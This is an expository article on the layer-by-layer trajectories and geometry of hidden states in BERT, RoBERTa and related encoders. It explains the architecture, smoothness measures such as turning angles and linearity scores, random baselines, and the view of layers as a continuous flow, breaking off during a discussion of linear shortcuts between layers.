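# The paths and geometry of hidden states in BERT and RoBERTa

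## How BERT and RoBERTa turn a sentence into layers of vectors

BERT and RoBERTa are neural networks that read a text and represent each word as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets one vector in a sentence about rivers and a different one in a sentence about loans. Google researchers released BERT in 2018, and Facebook AI released RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained differently, in 2019. Engineers use both models mostly to classify documents and to search, not to write text as a chatbot does. In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) observed that such systems often still ran on the original BERT, and they introduced ModernBERT, a newer relative with a partly different design.

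BERT and RoBERTa start with a vector for each word that doesn't depend on the other words, then update it at every layer. The vector after a given layer is the word's hidden state at that layer. A hidden state of 768 numbers is also a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Researchers ask whether a word's successive points form a smooth path, what shape the whole cloud of points has, and how the path and the shape relate to grammar and meaning.

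### From words to the first vectors

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates part of its method with the sentence "my dog is hairy", which is short enough to follow all the way through. BERT first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. Each of these four words is one token, but a rarer word such as "flightless" becomes two, "flight" and "less". BERT then adds a special marker at the start, whose final vector represents the whole text in classification tasks, and a separator at the end, for a total of six tokens.

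Each token's first vector is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token, one for its position, and one for the text segment it belongs to (BERT can take two segments at once). The model adds them number by number, so if the vector for "dog" were (2, 1), the vector for the third position (0.5, −1), and the segment vector (0, 0), the sum would be (2.5, 0). The position vector is necessary because the network has no other source of information about word order.

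BERT-base, the smaller version, then applies 12 layers. Each layer takes in six vectors of 768 numbers and outputs six new ones. Counting the input, each token ends up with 13 vectors and the whole sentence with 78. BERT-large has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector. RoBERTa comes in the same two sizes.

### What happens inside a layer

The layer design comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the first transformer, built for machine translation. A layer applies attention and then a feed-forward network.

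Attention moves information between tokens. From each token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, three shorter vectors that result from multiplication with learned matrices. To update "dog", the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token, "dog" included. (A dot product multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results.) It divides each score by the square root of the key's length in numbers, d, and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, an operation that goes by the name of softmax. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

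Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

If the weights are 0.5 for "hairy", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "my", the output for "dog" is the sum of the three words' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Every layer of BERT-base runs twelve of these computations, called "heads", in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and works with 64-number vectors, and a final matrix combines the heads' joined outputs into one 768-number vector.

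BERT can use "hairy" to compute the hidden states of "dog" because it is an encoder, a transformer in which every token can attend to the words on both sides. A decoder, such as GPT-2, gives all later tokens zero weight by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, so the hidden states of "dog" are the same whatever comes after it.

The feed-forward network then works on each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, passes each through a curved function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero, and compresses the result back to 768. Each layer has its own matrices, which it applies to every token.

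The layer adds the output of each of its two parts to the vector that part received, rather than replacing it. This is called a residual connection, which *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) applied to image networks. If attention's output is close to zero, the sum stays close to the input. Much of the intuition that a word's vector should move gradually through the layers comes from this addition.

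After the addition comes layer normalisation, a technique that dates from *Layer Normalization* (2016). It subtracts the mean μ of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned offset β to each coordinate:

LayerNorm(v) = γ (v − μ) / σ + β

With γ at 1 and β at 0, layer normalization turns the vector (2, 4, 6), which has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.63, into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). It turns (20, 40, 60) into the same vector, so the original size is lost. Before the learned scales and offsets are applied, the output always has length √n, where n is the count of numbers in the vector. For BERT-base, that length is about 27.7. All hidden states therefore lie on one sphere until the scales and offsets stretch and shift it, differently at each layer.

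Put together, the update of one token is

x(l+1) = LayerNorm(x(l) + f(x(l)))

where f stands for attention or the feed-forward network. In the case of attention, f also depends on the other tokens' vectors. A layer performs this update twice, as the equations in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) spell out, once for each part. If l counts whole layers, the formula is shorthand, because it leaves out the normalisation halfway through. The hidden states that researchers usually record are the ones after the second update.

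### Normalising after or before the addition

BERT normalises after the addition, and so does RoBERTa. ModernBERT, like most recent transformers, normalises the input to each part and leaves the sum alone:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(LayerNorm(x(l)))

The motive for the change was easier training. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved that the older order produces large expected gradients (the values used to adjust each parameter) near the output when training begins. Training therefore has to start with tiny adjustments and gradually increase them. On a German–English translation task, a model with the older order scored only 8.45 without this warm-up and about 34 with it on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With normalisation before each part, they could drop the warm-up.

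In ModernBERT, the difference between two successive hidden states is exactly what the layer added, but this isn't true in BERT, because BERT normalises after the addition. For example, suppose the current hidden state in BERT is (−1.22, 0, 1.22) and attention adds (1.22, 1.22, 0). The sum is (0, 1.22, 1.22), which normalisation turns into (−1.41, 0.71, 0.71). The first number falls from −1.22 to −1.41, even though attention added 1.22 to it.

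*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the hidden state as a "residual stream", a running sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added since. This popular picture applies only partly to BERT, because the paper focuses on decoders and sets normalisation aside. In BERT, each normalisation rescales the entire sum so far, including old contributions. Even where the running sum is exact, additive updates do not make the whole computation linear, as the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains. If someone adds a vector v to a hidden state at layer 3, the state at layer 10 does not simply shift by v, because every layer in between responds non-linearly to the altered input.

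The position of normalisation also affects the size of hidden states. *Peri-LN* (2025) reports that their size stays mostly constant through the layers when normalisation follows the addition, but can grow exponentially with depth when normalisation comes before it. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) also notes this growth. In a model with such growth, a raw distance of 10 between two hidden states may be a large move in the early layers and a small one near the end, so distance measurements from BERT can't be assumed to apply to newer encoders.

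### Masked-word training and what RoBERTa changed

All the matrices start as random numbers, and BERT learns useful values by restoring missing words. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, say "hairy" in the example. It replaces a chosen token with a mask marker 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%. An output step then uses the final hidden state at that position to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the matrices to make "hairy" more probable. Devlin and colleagues argued that because any word might be a random substitute, the model has to maintain a context-based representation of every token, including unmasked ones.

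BERT trained at the same time on a second task, which was to predict from the final vector of the start marker whether one stretch of text followed another. The second stretch was the real continuation in half of the inputs and a random stretch from elsewhere in the other half. Devlin and colleagues found that removing this next-sentence task lowered accuracy on QNLI, a test of matching questions to sentences that answer them, from 88.4% to 84.9%.

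Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, came to the opposite conclusion about next-sentence prediction. Their models did as well or slightly better without it, provided the input was a continuous run of full sentences. They suspected that the earlier experiment had removed the task but kept the paired input format, which would explain the drop in performance. RoBERTa omits the task. It also draws a new mask each time a text is used in training, whereas BERT's program prepared ten masked copies of each text in advance and reused each about four times. Compared with BERT, the training text grew from 16 to 160 gigabytes, the batches from 256 sequences to about 8,000, and the vocabulary from 30,000 to 50,000 entries.

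On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, BERT-large scored 86.6%. RoBERTa-large scored 89.0% when trained on roughly the same text as BERT, and 90.2% when trained on all the data for the longest time. Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT had been badly undertrained.

Warner and colleagues' ModernBERT departs further from the original BERT. It adds no position vector to the input, so the first vector of "dog" is the same wherever the word appears. Instead, it rotates the queries and keys inside attention by an angle that depends on position. Two thirds of its layers also restrict attention to a window of 128 tokens.

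| | BERT | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers (base / large) | 12 / 24 | 12 / 24 | 22 / 28 |
| Numbers per hidden state | 768 / 1,024 | 768 / 1,024 | 768 / 1,024 |
| Normalisation | after the addition | after the addition | before each part |
| Position | vector added to the input | vector added to the input | rotation inside attention |
| Reach of attention | whole input | whole input | whole input in every third layer |
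| Share of tokens chosen for prediction | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| Next-sentence task | yes | no | no |
| Training text | 16 GB | 160 GB | 2 trillion tokens |
| Longest input | 512 tokens | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens |

The layers in BERT and RoBERTa work the same way, so any difference in geometry between the two models must come from training or vocabulary. Almost any row of the table could account for a difference between BERT and ModernBERT.

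### Distance, direction and projection

Nearly all research on hidden states uses the same four measurements. The first is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points. It is the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates. The points (1, 2) and (4, 6) differ by 3 and 4, so they are √(9 + 16) = 5 apart.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite). The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1 although they are 5 apart, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. In the normalisation example above, the cosine between what attention added and the resulting change in the hidden state is 0.41, an angle of about 66°. In 768 dimensions, two directions picked at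 random nearly always have a cosine within 0.1 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 would be very unlikely by chance if the vectors were spread evenly across directions.

Projection onto a subspace keeps the part of a vector that lies along chosen directions and drops the rest. Projecting (2, 3, 6) onto the plane of the first two coordinates gives (2, 3, 0). Projecting (2, 3, −6) gives the same result, so points that coincide after projection may be far apart in the full space. The directions don't have to follow the coordinate axes. The dot product of (2, 1) with the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) is 2, so the projection of (2, 1) onto that direction is 2 times (0.6, 0.8), or (1.2, 1.6).

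Principal components are directions computed from the data. The first is the direction along which the points vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For the points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the first principal component is the diagonal through (1, 1), which accounts for 80% of the variance, and the second is the other diagonal, which accounts for the remaining 20%. Researchers often plot hidden states on the first two components because 768 dimensions can't be plotted directly. Such plots can distort the shape of a path. For example, the path (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 5), (2, 0, 0) doubles back sharply, but its projection onto the first two coordinates is a straight line.

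### Two things called a trajectory

The 78 vectors of "my dog is hairy" form a grid, with a column for each of the six tokens, one row for the input, and one row for each of the twelve layers. Papers use "trajectory" for both a path down a column and a path along a row.

A layer trajectory runs down a column, following the hidden state of one token, such as "dog", from layer to layer. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano, 2025) follows the tokens of a 69-word paragraph about a library through all twelve layers of BERT-base and plots their paths on two principal components. It measures how much such paths bend by the turning angle between successive steps and by the ratio of the path's total length to the straight-line distance between its endpoints.

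A sentence trajectory runs along a row, from "my" to "dog" to "is" to "hairy" at a single layer. Most work on sentence trajectories concerns decoders. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured them in Gemma 2, a family of decoders from Google. On natural language, the trajectories became straighter as the preceding context grew, and straighter trajectories were associated with better predictions. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) reports that both kinds of trajectory straighten briefly at the ends of sentences, in a large language model and not in BERT or RoBERTa.

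A result about one kind of trajectory implies nothing about the other. The sentence trajectory also means something different in an encoder. In a decoder, its points follow the order of reading, and a new word adds a point without changing the earlier ones. BERT computes the whole row at once, so after the first layer the hidden state of "my" can contain information from the later word "hairy". Adding "today" to the end of the sentence can move every point in the row. Down a column, however, the points follow the order of computation in both encoders and decoders.

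## What a smooth path through the layers would mean and how to measure it

A layer trajectory in BERT-base is 13 points with nothing between them. Calculus calls a curve smooth if it has derivatives, but separate points have none, and it is possible to draw a smooth curve through any 13 points, however erratic. "Smooth" therefore needs some other definition. Research on hidden states uses at least four:

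- Each step is small compared with the hidden state it starts from.
- Successive steps point in roughly the same direction.
- A simple rule, usually multiplication by a matrix, predicts the next hidden state from the current one.
- Inputs that start close together stay close together.

A path can have some of these properties without the others, so calling it smooth means little without specifying the measure.

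### Small steps

The relative step size at layer l is the length of the step divided by the length of the hidden state it starts from (double bars stand for length):

‖x(l+1) − x(l)‖ / ‖x(l)‖

The adjacent-layer cosine, the cosine similarity between x(l) and x(l+1), is a related measure that ignores changes in length. If the two states are equally long, as they roughly are in BERT, a cosine of c means a relative step of √(2 − 2c). Even a cosine of 0.9 means a step 45% as long as the hidden state, and a cosine of 0.99 means a step 14% as long.

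Both measures assume that a coordinate keeps its meaning from one layer to the next. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) justifies this assumption by arguing that the residual connection limits how much a layer can rotate the whole space. The argument is weaker for BERT, because its learned scales and offsets stretch and shift the states differently at each layer.

An early use of "smooth" in this sense describes ALBERT, a variant of BERT that reuses the same matrices in every layer. In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured the distance and the angle between the input and output of each of 24 layers, and called the transitions "much smoother" than those of BERT-large. ALBERT's steps were smaller but did not shrink to zero. *Pre-Training a Graph Recurrent Network for Language Representation* (2022) reports distances that rise and fall from layer to layer in the large versions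 of both BERT and RoBERTa. These distances don't show whether a path keeps its direction, because a token that jumped back and forth between two points would also have steps of equal length.

### A steady direction

Write Δ(l) = x(l) − x(l−1) for the step that layer l makes. The turning angle between two successive steps is

θ(l) = arccos( Δ(l) · Δ(l+1) / (‖Δ(l)‖ ‖Δ(l+1)‖) )

Twelve steps give eleven turning angles. The length-to-chord ratio describes the path as a whole:

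R = (‖Δ(1)‖ + … + ‖Δ(N)‖) / ‖x(N) − x(0)‖

For the path (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 4), the turning angle is 90°, the length is 7 and the chord is 5, so R is 1.4. A straight path has an R of 1.

Papers report turning angles in different units. Di Sipio and colleagues use degrees. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, use radians for their decoders, and *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* uses 1 minus the cosine, so a right angle appears as 90, 1.57 or 1. The same formula applies to sentence trajectories. In decoders, *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the angle over three successive turns between words. Hosseini and colleagues add a second measure, Menger curvature. They rescale both steps to length 1, fit a circle through the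 three points and take the reciprocal of its radius. For a single turn with angle θ, this equals 2 sin(θ/2), so both measures rank single turns in the same order.

R can be high even when every turning angle is small, because the angles compare only neighbouring steps, while the chord depends on how every step relates to every other. For example, someone walking round a regular twelve-sided polygon turns by only 30° at each corner, but after eleven sides is just one side length from the start, which gives an R of 11.

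### A rule that predicts the next state

To test whether a layer acts like a simple map, researchers collect the hidden states of many tokens before the layer as the rows of a table X, and the states after it as the rows of Y. They then look for the matrix A that brings XA closest to Y. The relative error is

E = min over A of ‖XA − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

where the double bars now cover all the numbers in a table. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, subtract the mean from X and Y first and report 1 − E as a "linearity score". The score describes a layer's effect on many tokens. For one token it would be meaningless, because some matrix will turn any non-zero vector into any other.

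A matrix can perfectly fit up to 768 linearly independent hidden states from BERT-base, whatever the layer does to them. The problem persists with more tokens, because the expected score for completely unrelated X and Y is the number of dimensions divided by the number of tokens. For BERT-large, with 1,024 dimensions, that is 0.11 at 9,000 tokens. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by fitting its matrices on 9,000 sentences, with one token from each, and testing them on 3,000 others. It also scored each coordinate separately and averaged the results. The linearity score instead pools all coordinates, so a few with very large variance can dominate it.

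Small steps between layers guarantee a high linearity score. If every step is a tenth as long as the hidden state, with both measured from the mean, a map that just copies its input has a relative squared error of 0.1² = 0.01, so the linearity score is at least 0.99. Razzhigaev and colleagues found scores of about that size in decoders, but the scores fell considerably when they subtracted each layer's input from its output. Copying is therefore the right baseline for a fitted map, and Yom Din and colleagues found that a fitted matrix easily outperformed it in BERT-large.

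### Neighbours that stay neighbours

The last meaning does involve a derivative. There is no layer 3.5, but a layer is a differentiable function of its input, so one can ask how much it magnifies a tiny change ε:

growth = ‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖ / ‖ε‖

The local Lipschitz constant is the largest growth over all directions of ε as ε shrinks to zero. If it were 1.2 at every layer, a difference could grow by at most about ninefold over twelve layers. It may grow less, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the one that the next layer stretches most.

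In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) computed this constant for attention in BERT and GPT-2. On ordinary text it grew roughly as the fourth root of the number of tokens, so making a text sixteen times longer roughly doubled it. They proved an upper bound that grows as the square root, and constructed artificial inputs that reached this rate. Their figures exclude the residual addition and normalisation that follow attention, so they do not give the growth across a whole layer.

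Pandey and colleagues use a cruder version, the cosine between the hidden states of a prompt and a slightly edited prompt, such as "cat" and "a cat". This is easy to compute and close to what users of a model care about, but adding a word is not an infinitesimal change, so a low cosine could reflect a real difference in meaning.

### How the tests can disagree

Four invented examples in two dimensions give different patterns of results:

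- Zigzag: the path is (10, 0), (10, 1), (10, 0), (10, 1). One layer adds a tenth of the first number to the second, and the next layer subtracts it again.
- Doubling: the path is (1, 0), (2, 0), (4, 0), (8, 0).
- Quarter turns: the path is (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1), because every layer rotates its input by 90°.
- Sorting: tokens start at (10, y), with y spread evenly between −1 and 1. If y is beyond 0.5 in either direction, the second number rises by 1 at every layer. Otherwise it falls by 1 at every layer.

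| | Relative step | Adjacent cosine | Turning angle | R | Linear-map error | Largest growth in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag | 0.10 | 0.995 | 180° | 3 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Doubling | 1 | 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Quarter turns | 1.41 | 0 | 90° | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Sorting | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0° | 1 | 0.75 (first layer) | over 100 |

In the sorting example, every token moves in a straight line by small steps, so each path looks as smooth as possible. But the tokens at y = 0.49 and y = 0.51 move in opposite directions, so the distance between them jumps from 0.02 to 2.02 in one layer. No matrix predicts this split well, because tokens at both ends of the range move up and those in the middle move down.

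Such disagreements can also occur in real models. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small decoders with a penalty that pushed the adjacent-layer cosine towards 1. The penalty drew neighbouring states together, but the linearity score fell at every layer, which they call contradictory. They tentatively suggest that the model made up for the reduced variation between layers with more non-linear processing.

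### What random steps look like

A turning angle of 90° is typical of chance in 768 dimensions, so it does not indicate an unusually sharp bend. The squared dot products of a random unit vector with n perpendicular axes sum to 1, so each averages 1/n. The dot product of two random unit vectors averages 0, so its standard deviation is 1/√n. In BERT-base, that is 0.036, or about 2° on either side of 90°.

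Di Sipio and colleagues count angles below 80° as flat and angles above 100° as sharp. Both cutoffs are nearly five standard deviations from the average for random directions. Their null model for BERT-base keeps the length of every step but draws its direction at random. It produced an average of 0.00 flat angles and 0.00 sharp angles out of 1,100.

The baseline for R follows from the same fact. The squared chord is

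‖Δ(1) + … + Δ(N)‖² = Σ ‖Δ(i)‖² + 2 Σ Δ(i) · Δ(j)

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different steps. For random directions it is close to zero. If all N steps have length s, the chord is then about s√N while the path has length sN, so

R ≈ √N

For steps of equal length, the baseline for R is √N, which is 3.46 for the 12 steps of BERT-base and 4.90 for the 24 steps of BERT-large. An R of 4 would therefore mean that steps tend to cancel in BERT-base and to reinforce each other in BERT-large. Unequal steps lower the baseline, because it is the sum of the step lengths divided by the square root of their summed squares, which can't exceed √N. The null models of Di Sipio and colleagues, with 1,000 artificial trajectories per word, had an average R of 3.42 for BERT-base, 4.72 for BERT-large and 3.24 for RoBERTa-base. The steps of RoBERTa-base must therefore be less equal than those of BERT-base.

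Random directions may still be the wrong comparison for BERT, because normalisation keeps hidden states from drifting away indefinitely. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a random walk with a pull towards the centre. In high dimensions, its distance from the centre grows as the square root of the number of steps until the pull balances the drift, and then the walk wanders over a sphere.

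A walk that stays on a sphere has to undo part of its earlier movement. If c is the cosine between successive positions measured from the sphere's centre, the cosine of the turning angle averages −(1 − c)/2, and R is about N√((1 − c)/(1 − cᴺ)). With 12 steps, the turning angle is 93° and R is 4.5 when c is 0.9, 104° and 8.5 when c is 0.5, and 120° and 12 when each position is independent of the last. A null model with free random directions gives an R of about 3.46, but it does not rule out that a much higher R results from confinement to a sphere, without any meaningful pattern in the turns.

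Pandey and colleagues use two other controls: one shuffles the order of the layers, and the other replaces the trained model with an untrained one of the same design. The untrained model is the more useful check on smoothness because it keeps the residual connections and normalisation. They report that cosines between adjacent layers stayed above 0.92 in untrained decoders, higher than in trained ones. If that holds, a high cosine is not evidence of learning. Their numbers may be unreliable, though, because one figure caption in the paper refers to "mock data".

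### Plots, averages and the common mean

Plotting a trajectory on its first two principal components can make a jagged path look smooth. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, who were studying how a network's parameters move during training, proved that this happens to a long random walk in high dimensions. The walk's position on each component follows a cosine wave, and the first two waves form an arch when plotted against each other. Component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second.

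Thirteen points are enough to produce this effect. For a walk of 12 equal steps in random directions, the same kind of calculation gives the first two components 61% and 16% of the variance. The turning angles in the plot average about 11° and never exceed about 27°, while those in the full space are all close to 90°. The plot leaves out the remaining components, which contain the jaggedness. Pandey and colleagues use projections only for their pictures and compute every measure in the full space.

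Averaging over tokens can also produce a path that is straighter than the individual tokens' paths. Suppose each token's step has a shared part of length 1, which points the same way at every layer, and an individual part of length 3 in a random direction. For a single token, the cosine between successive steps is about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, a turning angle of 84°. Averaging 100 tokens shrinks the individual part to about 0.3, so the cosine rises to about 1/(1 + 0.09) = 0.92 and the angle drops to 23°. Pandey and colleagues average over all the tokens of a prompt before they measure anything, and acknowledge that this can hide the behavior of individual tokens.

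Measuring each token and averaging the results is safer, but it can also mislead. If half the turns are 60° and half are 120°, their mean is 90°, the same as for random steps. Counting flat and sharp angles separately, as Di Sipio and colleagues do, would distinguish the two cases. Smaller choices also matter. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* averages the pieces of each word and leaves out the input vectors. In BERT-base, leaving out the input vectors would remove one step and lower the random baseline for R from 3.46 to 3.32.

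Many studies subtract a common mean from the hidden states before computing cosines, since a large shared component can hide differences between vectors. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), changes it to −1. *Pre-Training a Graph Recurrent Network for Language Representation* reports that randomly chosen tokens in RoBERTa's output mostly have cosines between 0.8 and 1, so a cosine of 0.9 between a token's states at two adjacent layers might be no higher than that between two unrelated words.

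The choice of which mean to subtract also matters. Subtracting a single mean, computed over all layers, changes cosines and relative step sizes but not the steps themselves, so turning angles and R stay the same. Subtracting each layer's own mean removes the movement that all tokens share. In the example with shared and individual parts, this would change the turning angle of a single token from 84° to 90°.

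The mean of the states can account for most of a linear map's score. If the mean makes up 90% of the summed squared length of the states after a layer, a map that predicts this mean for every token scores 0.9 without centring and 0 with it. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026), a tool for models that process both images and text, defines the linearity score with and without centring.

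## The view that layers follow a continuous flow

On this view, the 13 hidden states of a token in BERT-base are points along a continuous path. The layer number represents time, and tokens move through the space according to a law of motion, like particles in a fluid. If this is right, it explains why layer trajectories are smooth, and differential equations apply to them.

### A layer as one step in time

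A differential equation dx/dt = F(x, t) gives the velocity of a point at every place and time. The simplest way to solve one approximately is Euler's method, which follows the current velocity for a short time γ, then works out the new velocity and repeats:

x(t + γ) = x(t) + γ F(x(t), t)

For example, suppose the velocity always equals the position and the point starts at 1. Its true position at time 1 is about 2.72. Two steps of 0.5 give 2.25, and ten steps of 0.1 give 2.59. Smaller steps follow the true curve more closely.

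The residual update x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l)) has the same form, with f in place of γF. Researchers first drew this comparison for image networks. *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2019) extended it to transformers, where many tokens move at once and influence each other. The paper treats each token as a particle whose velocity has two parts, called diffusion and convection. Diffusion depends on the other particles, and the paper identifies it with attention. Convection depends only on the particle's own position, and the paper identifies it with the feed-forward network. A transformer layer applies attention and the feed-forward network in turn, which matches Lie–Trotter splitting, a numerical method that advances the two parts of an equation alternately instead of together.

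Lu and colleagues also used the comparison to design a new encoder. It follows Strang–Marchuk splitting, a more accurate shortcut that takes half a step of one part, a full step of the other, and then the remaining half-step of the first. The encoder has a feed-forward network on each side of attention, each half the usual width to keep the number of parameters the same. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it averaged 79.7, against 77.4 for a BERT-base they trained on the same data.

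The gain is real, but it is weak evidence that layers follow a continuous flow. The theorem that the second shortcut is more accurate assumes that each part is solved exactly. A transformer layer instead takes a single Euler step, and the error from that step is as large as the error the new pattern is supposed to remove. The paper also mentions a simpler explanation for the result, which is that more feed-forward steps work better when the parameters and the number of attention steps stay the same.

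### Tokens that attract one another

Later mathematical work mostly keeps attention and drops the feed-forward network. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues proved in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) that if the weights are the same at every depth, tokens tend towards limiting objects. The location of these objects depends on the initial tokens, and their type depends on the value matrix. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), the same group then added normalisation, which puts the tokens on a sphere.

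The sphere suits BERT, which normalises after each addition. Suppose a token is at (1, 0) and attention adds (0.1, 0.1). The sum is (1.1, 0.1), and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.996, 0.091). Rescaling has cancelled the movement away from the centre and kept most of the movement along the surface. In the limit of very small steps, only the movement along the surface remains, and the law of motion for token i is

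dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ ( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ ), with wᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·xₖ)

Here Pᵢ removes the component along xᵢ, the w's are attention weights, and β sets how strongly those weights depend on the similarity between tokens. Each token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, so they attract one another.

Two tokens that start at right angles show the effect of β. With β at 0, they attend equally to themselves and to each other, and the cosine between them after time t is tanh(t). The angle shrinks from 90° to 40° at t = 1 and to 15° at t = 2. With β at 5, each token attends almost entirely to itself, and the two start to move together about 75 times more slowly. With a large β, clusters can form because tokens that are already similar merge quickly, while separate groups barely affect each other.

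Mathematicians have proved that in three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement in this model eventually collapses to a single point, whatever the value of β. Geshkovski and colleagues also showed that the distance to that point shrinks exponentially if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens and the tokens start at random places. With that many dimensions, all the random starting points lie on one side of some plane through the centre. Every token moves towards the others, so the one nearest the plane can never get closer to it, and the whole group contracts. BERT-base meets the condition on dimensions, since it has 768 dimensions and accepts at most 512 tokens.

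The guaranteed rate of collapse can be as small as e^(−β), so collapse may take far more layers than any real model has. The more relevant prediction for BERT is the intermediate stage, in which tokens stay in several clusters for a long time. In simulations on a circle, Geshkovski and colleagues saw two clusters at β = 4 and three at β = 9, but in 2023 they could not explain them theoretically. There has since been some progress on the theory, and Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, describes collapse after long-lived states with multiple clusters as a central result.

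All this holds for a drastically simplified transformer:

- It has one attention head and no feed-forward network.
- Its matrices are the same at every layer.
- Its value matrix is the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. (The exponential result allows any query and key matrices.)
- It has no learned scales or offsets, and it runs for unlimited continuous time.

The value matrix matters most. If it is minus the identity, the tokens repel each other and spread out. A trained value matrix can attract tokens along some directions and repel them along others. The feed-forward network moves each token independently of the others. ModernBERT departs further from the model because it normalises before each sublayer and so doesn't return its hidden states to a sphere. Rigollet shows that the normalisation scheme changes how fast tokens draw together.

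### When a stack of layers is close to a flow

Lu and colleagues define γF as whatever the layer adds, so their argument applies to any residual network. Even the zigzag from the previous section, which steps forward and back forever, is a valid series of Euler steps. The claim that layers follow a continuous flow is informative only if the layers stay close to the solution of some reasonable differential equation.

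Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, worked out when this happens. They considered a network of N layers in which each adds f/N, and compared it with a differential equation whose velocity agrees with the layers at N evenly spaced times and varies smoothly in between. The distance between the network's path and the true solution is at most

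C (e^L − 1) / (2LN)

where L limits how much the velocity differs between nearby points, and C limits how fast the velocity changes along the path. If C is fixed, doubling the number of layers halves the error. But C includes N times the difference between neighbouring layers. If neighbours compute unrelated things, C grows in step with N, and extra layers don't help.

In an example from Sander and colleagues, the weights alternate between 1 and −1, and each layer adds its squared weight divided by N, the number of layers. The network ends at 1. A flow whose weight moves steadily from 1 to −1 and back passes through zero on the way, so it moves more slowly and ends at 1/3. The gap is 2/3 however many layers the network has. They also trained a 300-layer residual network whose paths cross. Paths of a differential equation can't cross in this way, because two points that met at the same time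 would follow the same path from then on.

A flow therefore needs steps that shrink as the total number of layers grows, and neighbouring layers that do similar things. BERT's design ensures neither. BERT-large has twice as many layers as BERT-base, but neither model divides a layer's output by the number of layers. The layers also start training from random matrices, so neighbouring layers don't resemble each other at first. Sander and colleagues proved that training can preserve smoothness across layers, but only for networks with linear layers, a small initial error and weights that start out close together.

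ALBERT fits this view much better because it applies the same layer repeatedly. Neighbouring layers are identical, the law of motion doesn't change with time, and one can run the model past its usual depth. Its learned normalisation scales also suit the spherical model. In ALBERT-xlarge they average 0.44 with a standard deviation of only 0.008, so they shrink the sphere almost evenly. ALBERT does less well on step size, since the steps that Lan and colleagues measured never shrink to zero.

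Experiments can test whether BERT behaves like a flow despite its design. A good approximation to a flow should take small steps, change its representations gradually, and tolerate small changes in layer order.

### Linear shortcuts and the size of steps

If each layer changed the hidden state only slightly, a state would be a fair substitute for the one a few layers later. Yom Din and colleagues tested this in BERT-large by copying the state at a masked position from one layer to another. Copying failed completely between most pairs of layers, and they concluded that every layer modifies the hidden states substantially.

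Multiplying an early hidden state by a fitted matrix also predicted BERT's output better than copying the state unchanged. They fed each version into BERT's output step and checked whether the top word was among the model's top one, five or ten final choices. Over the first ten layers, the fitted matrices succeeded in 8% to 52% of cases, depending on the layer and the number of words allowed, while copying succeeded in almost none. For the sentence "aldridge had shoulder surgery in", with the last word masked, BERT's final guesses were months such as "september". Halfway through the model, the fitted matrix gave years such as "2009", while copying gave "cyclist" and "emergencies".

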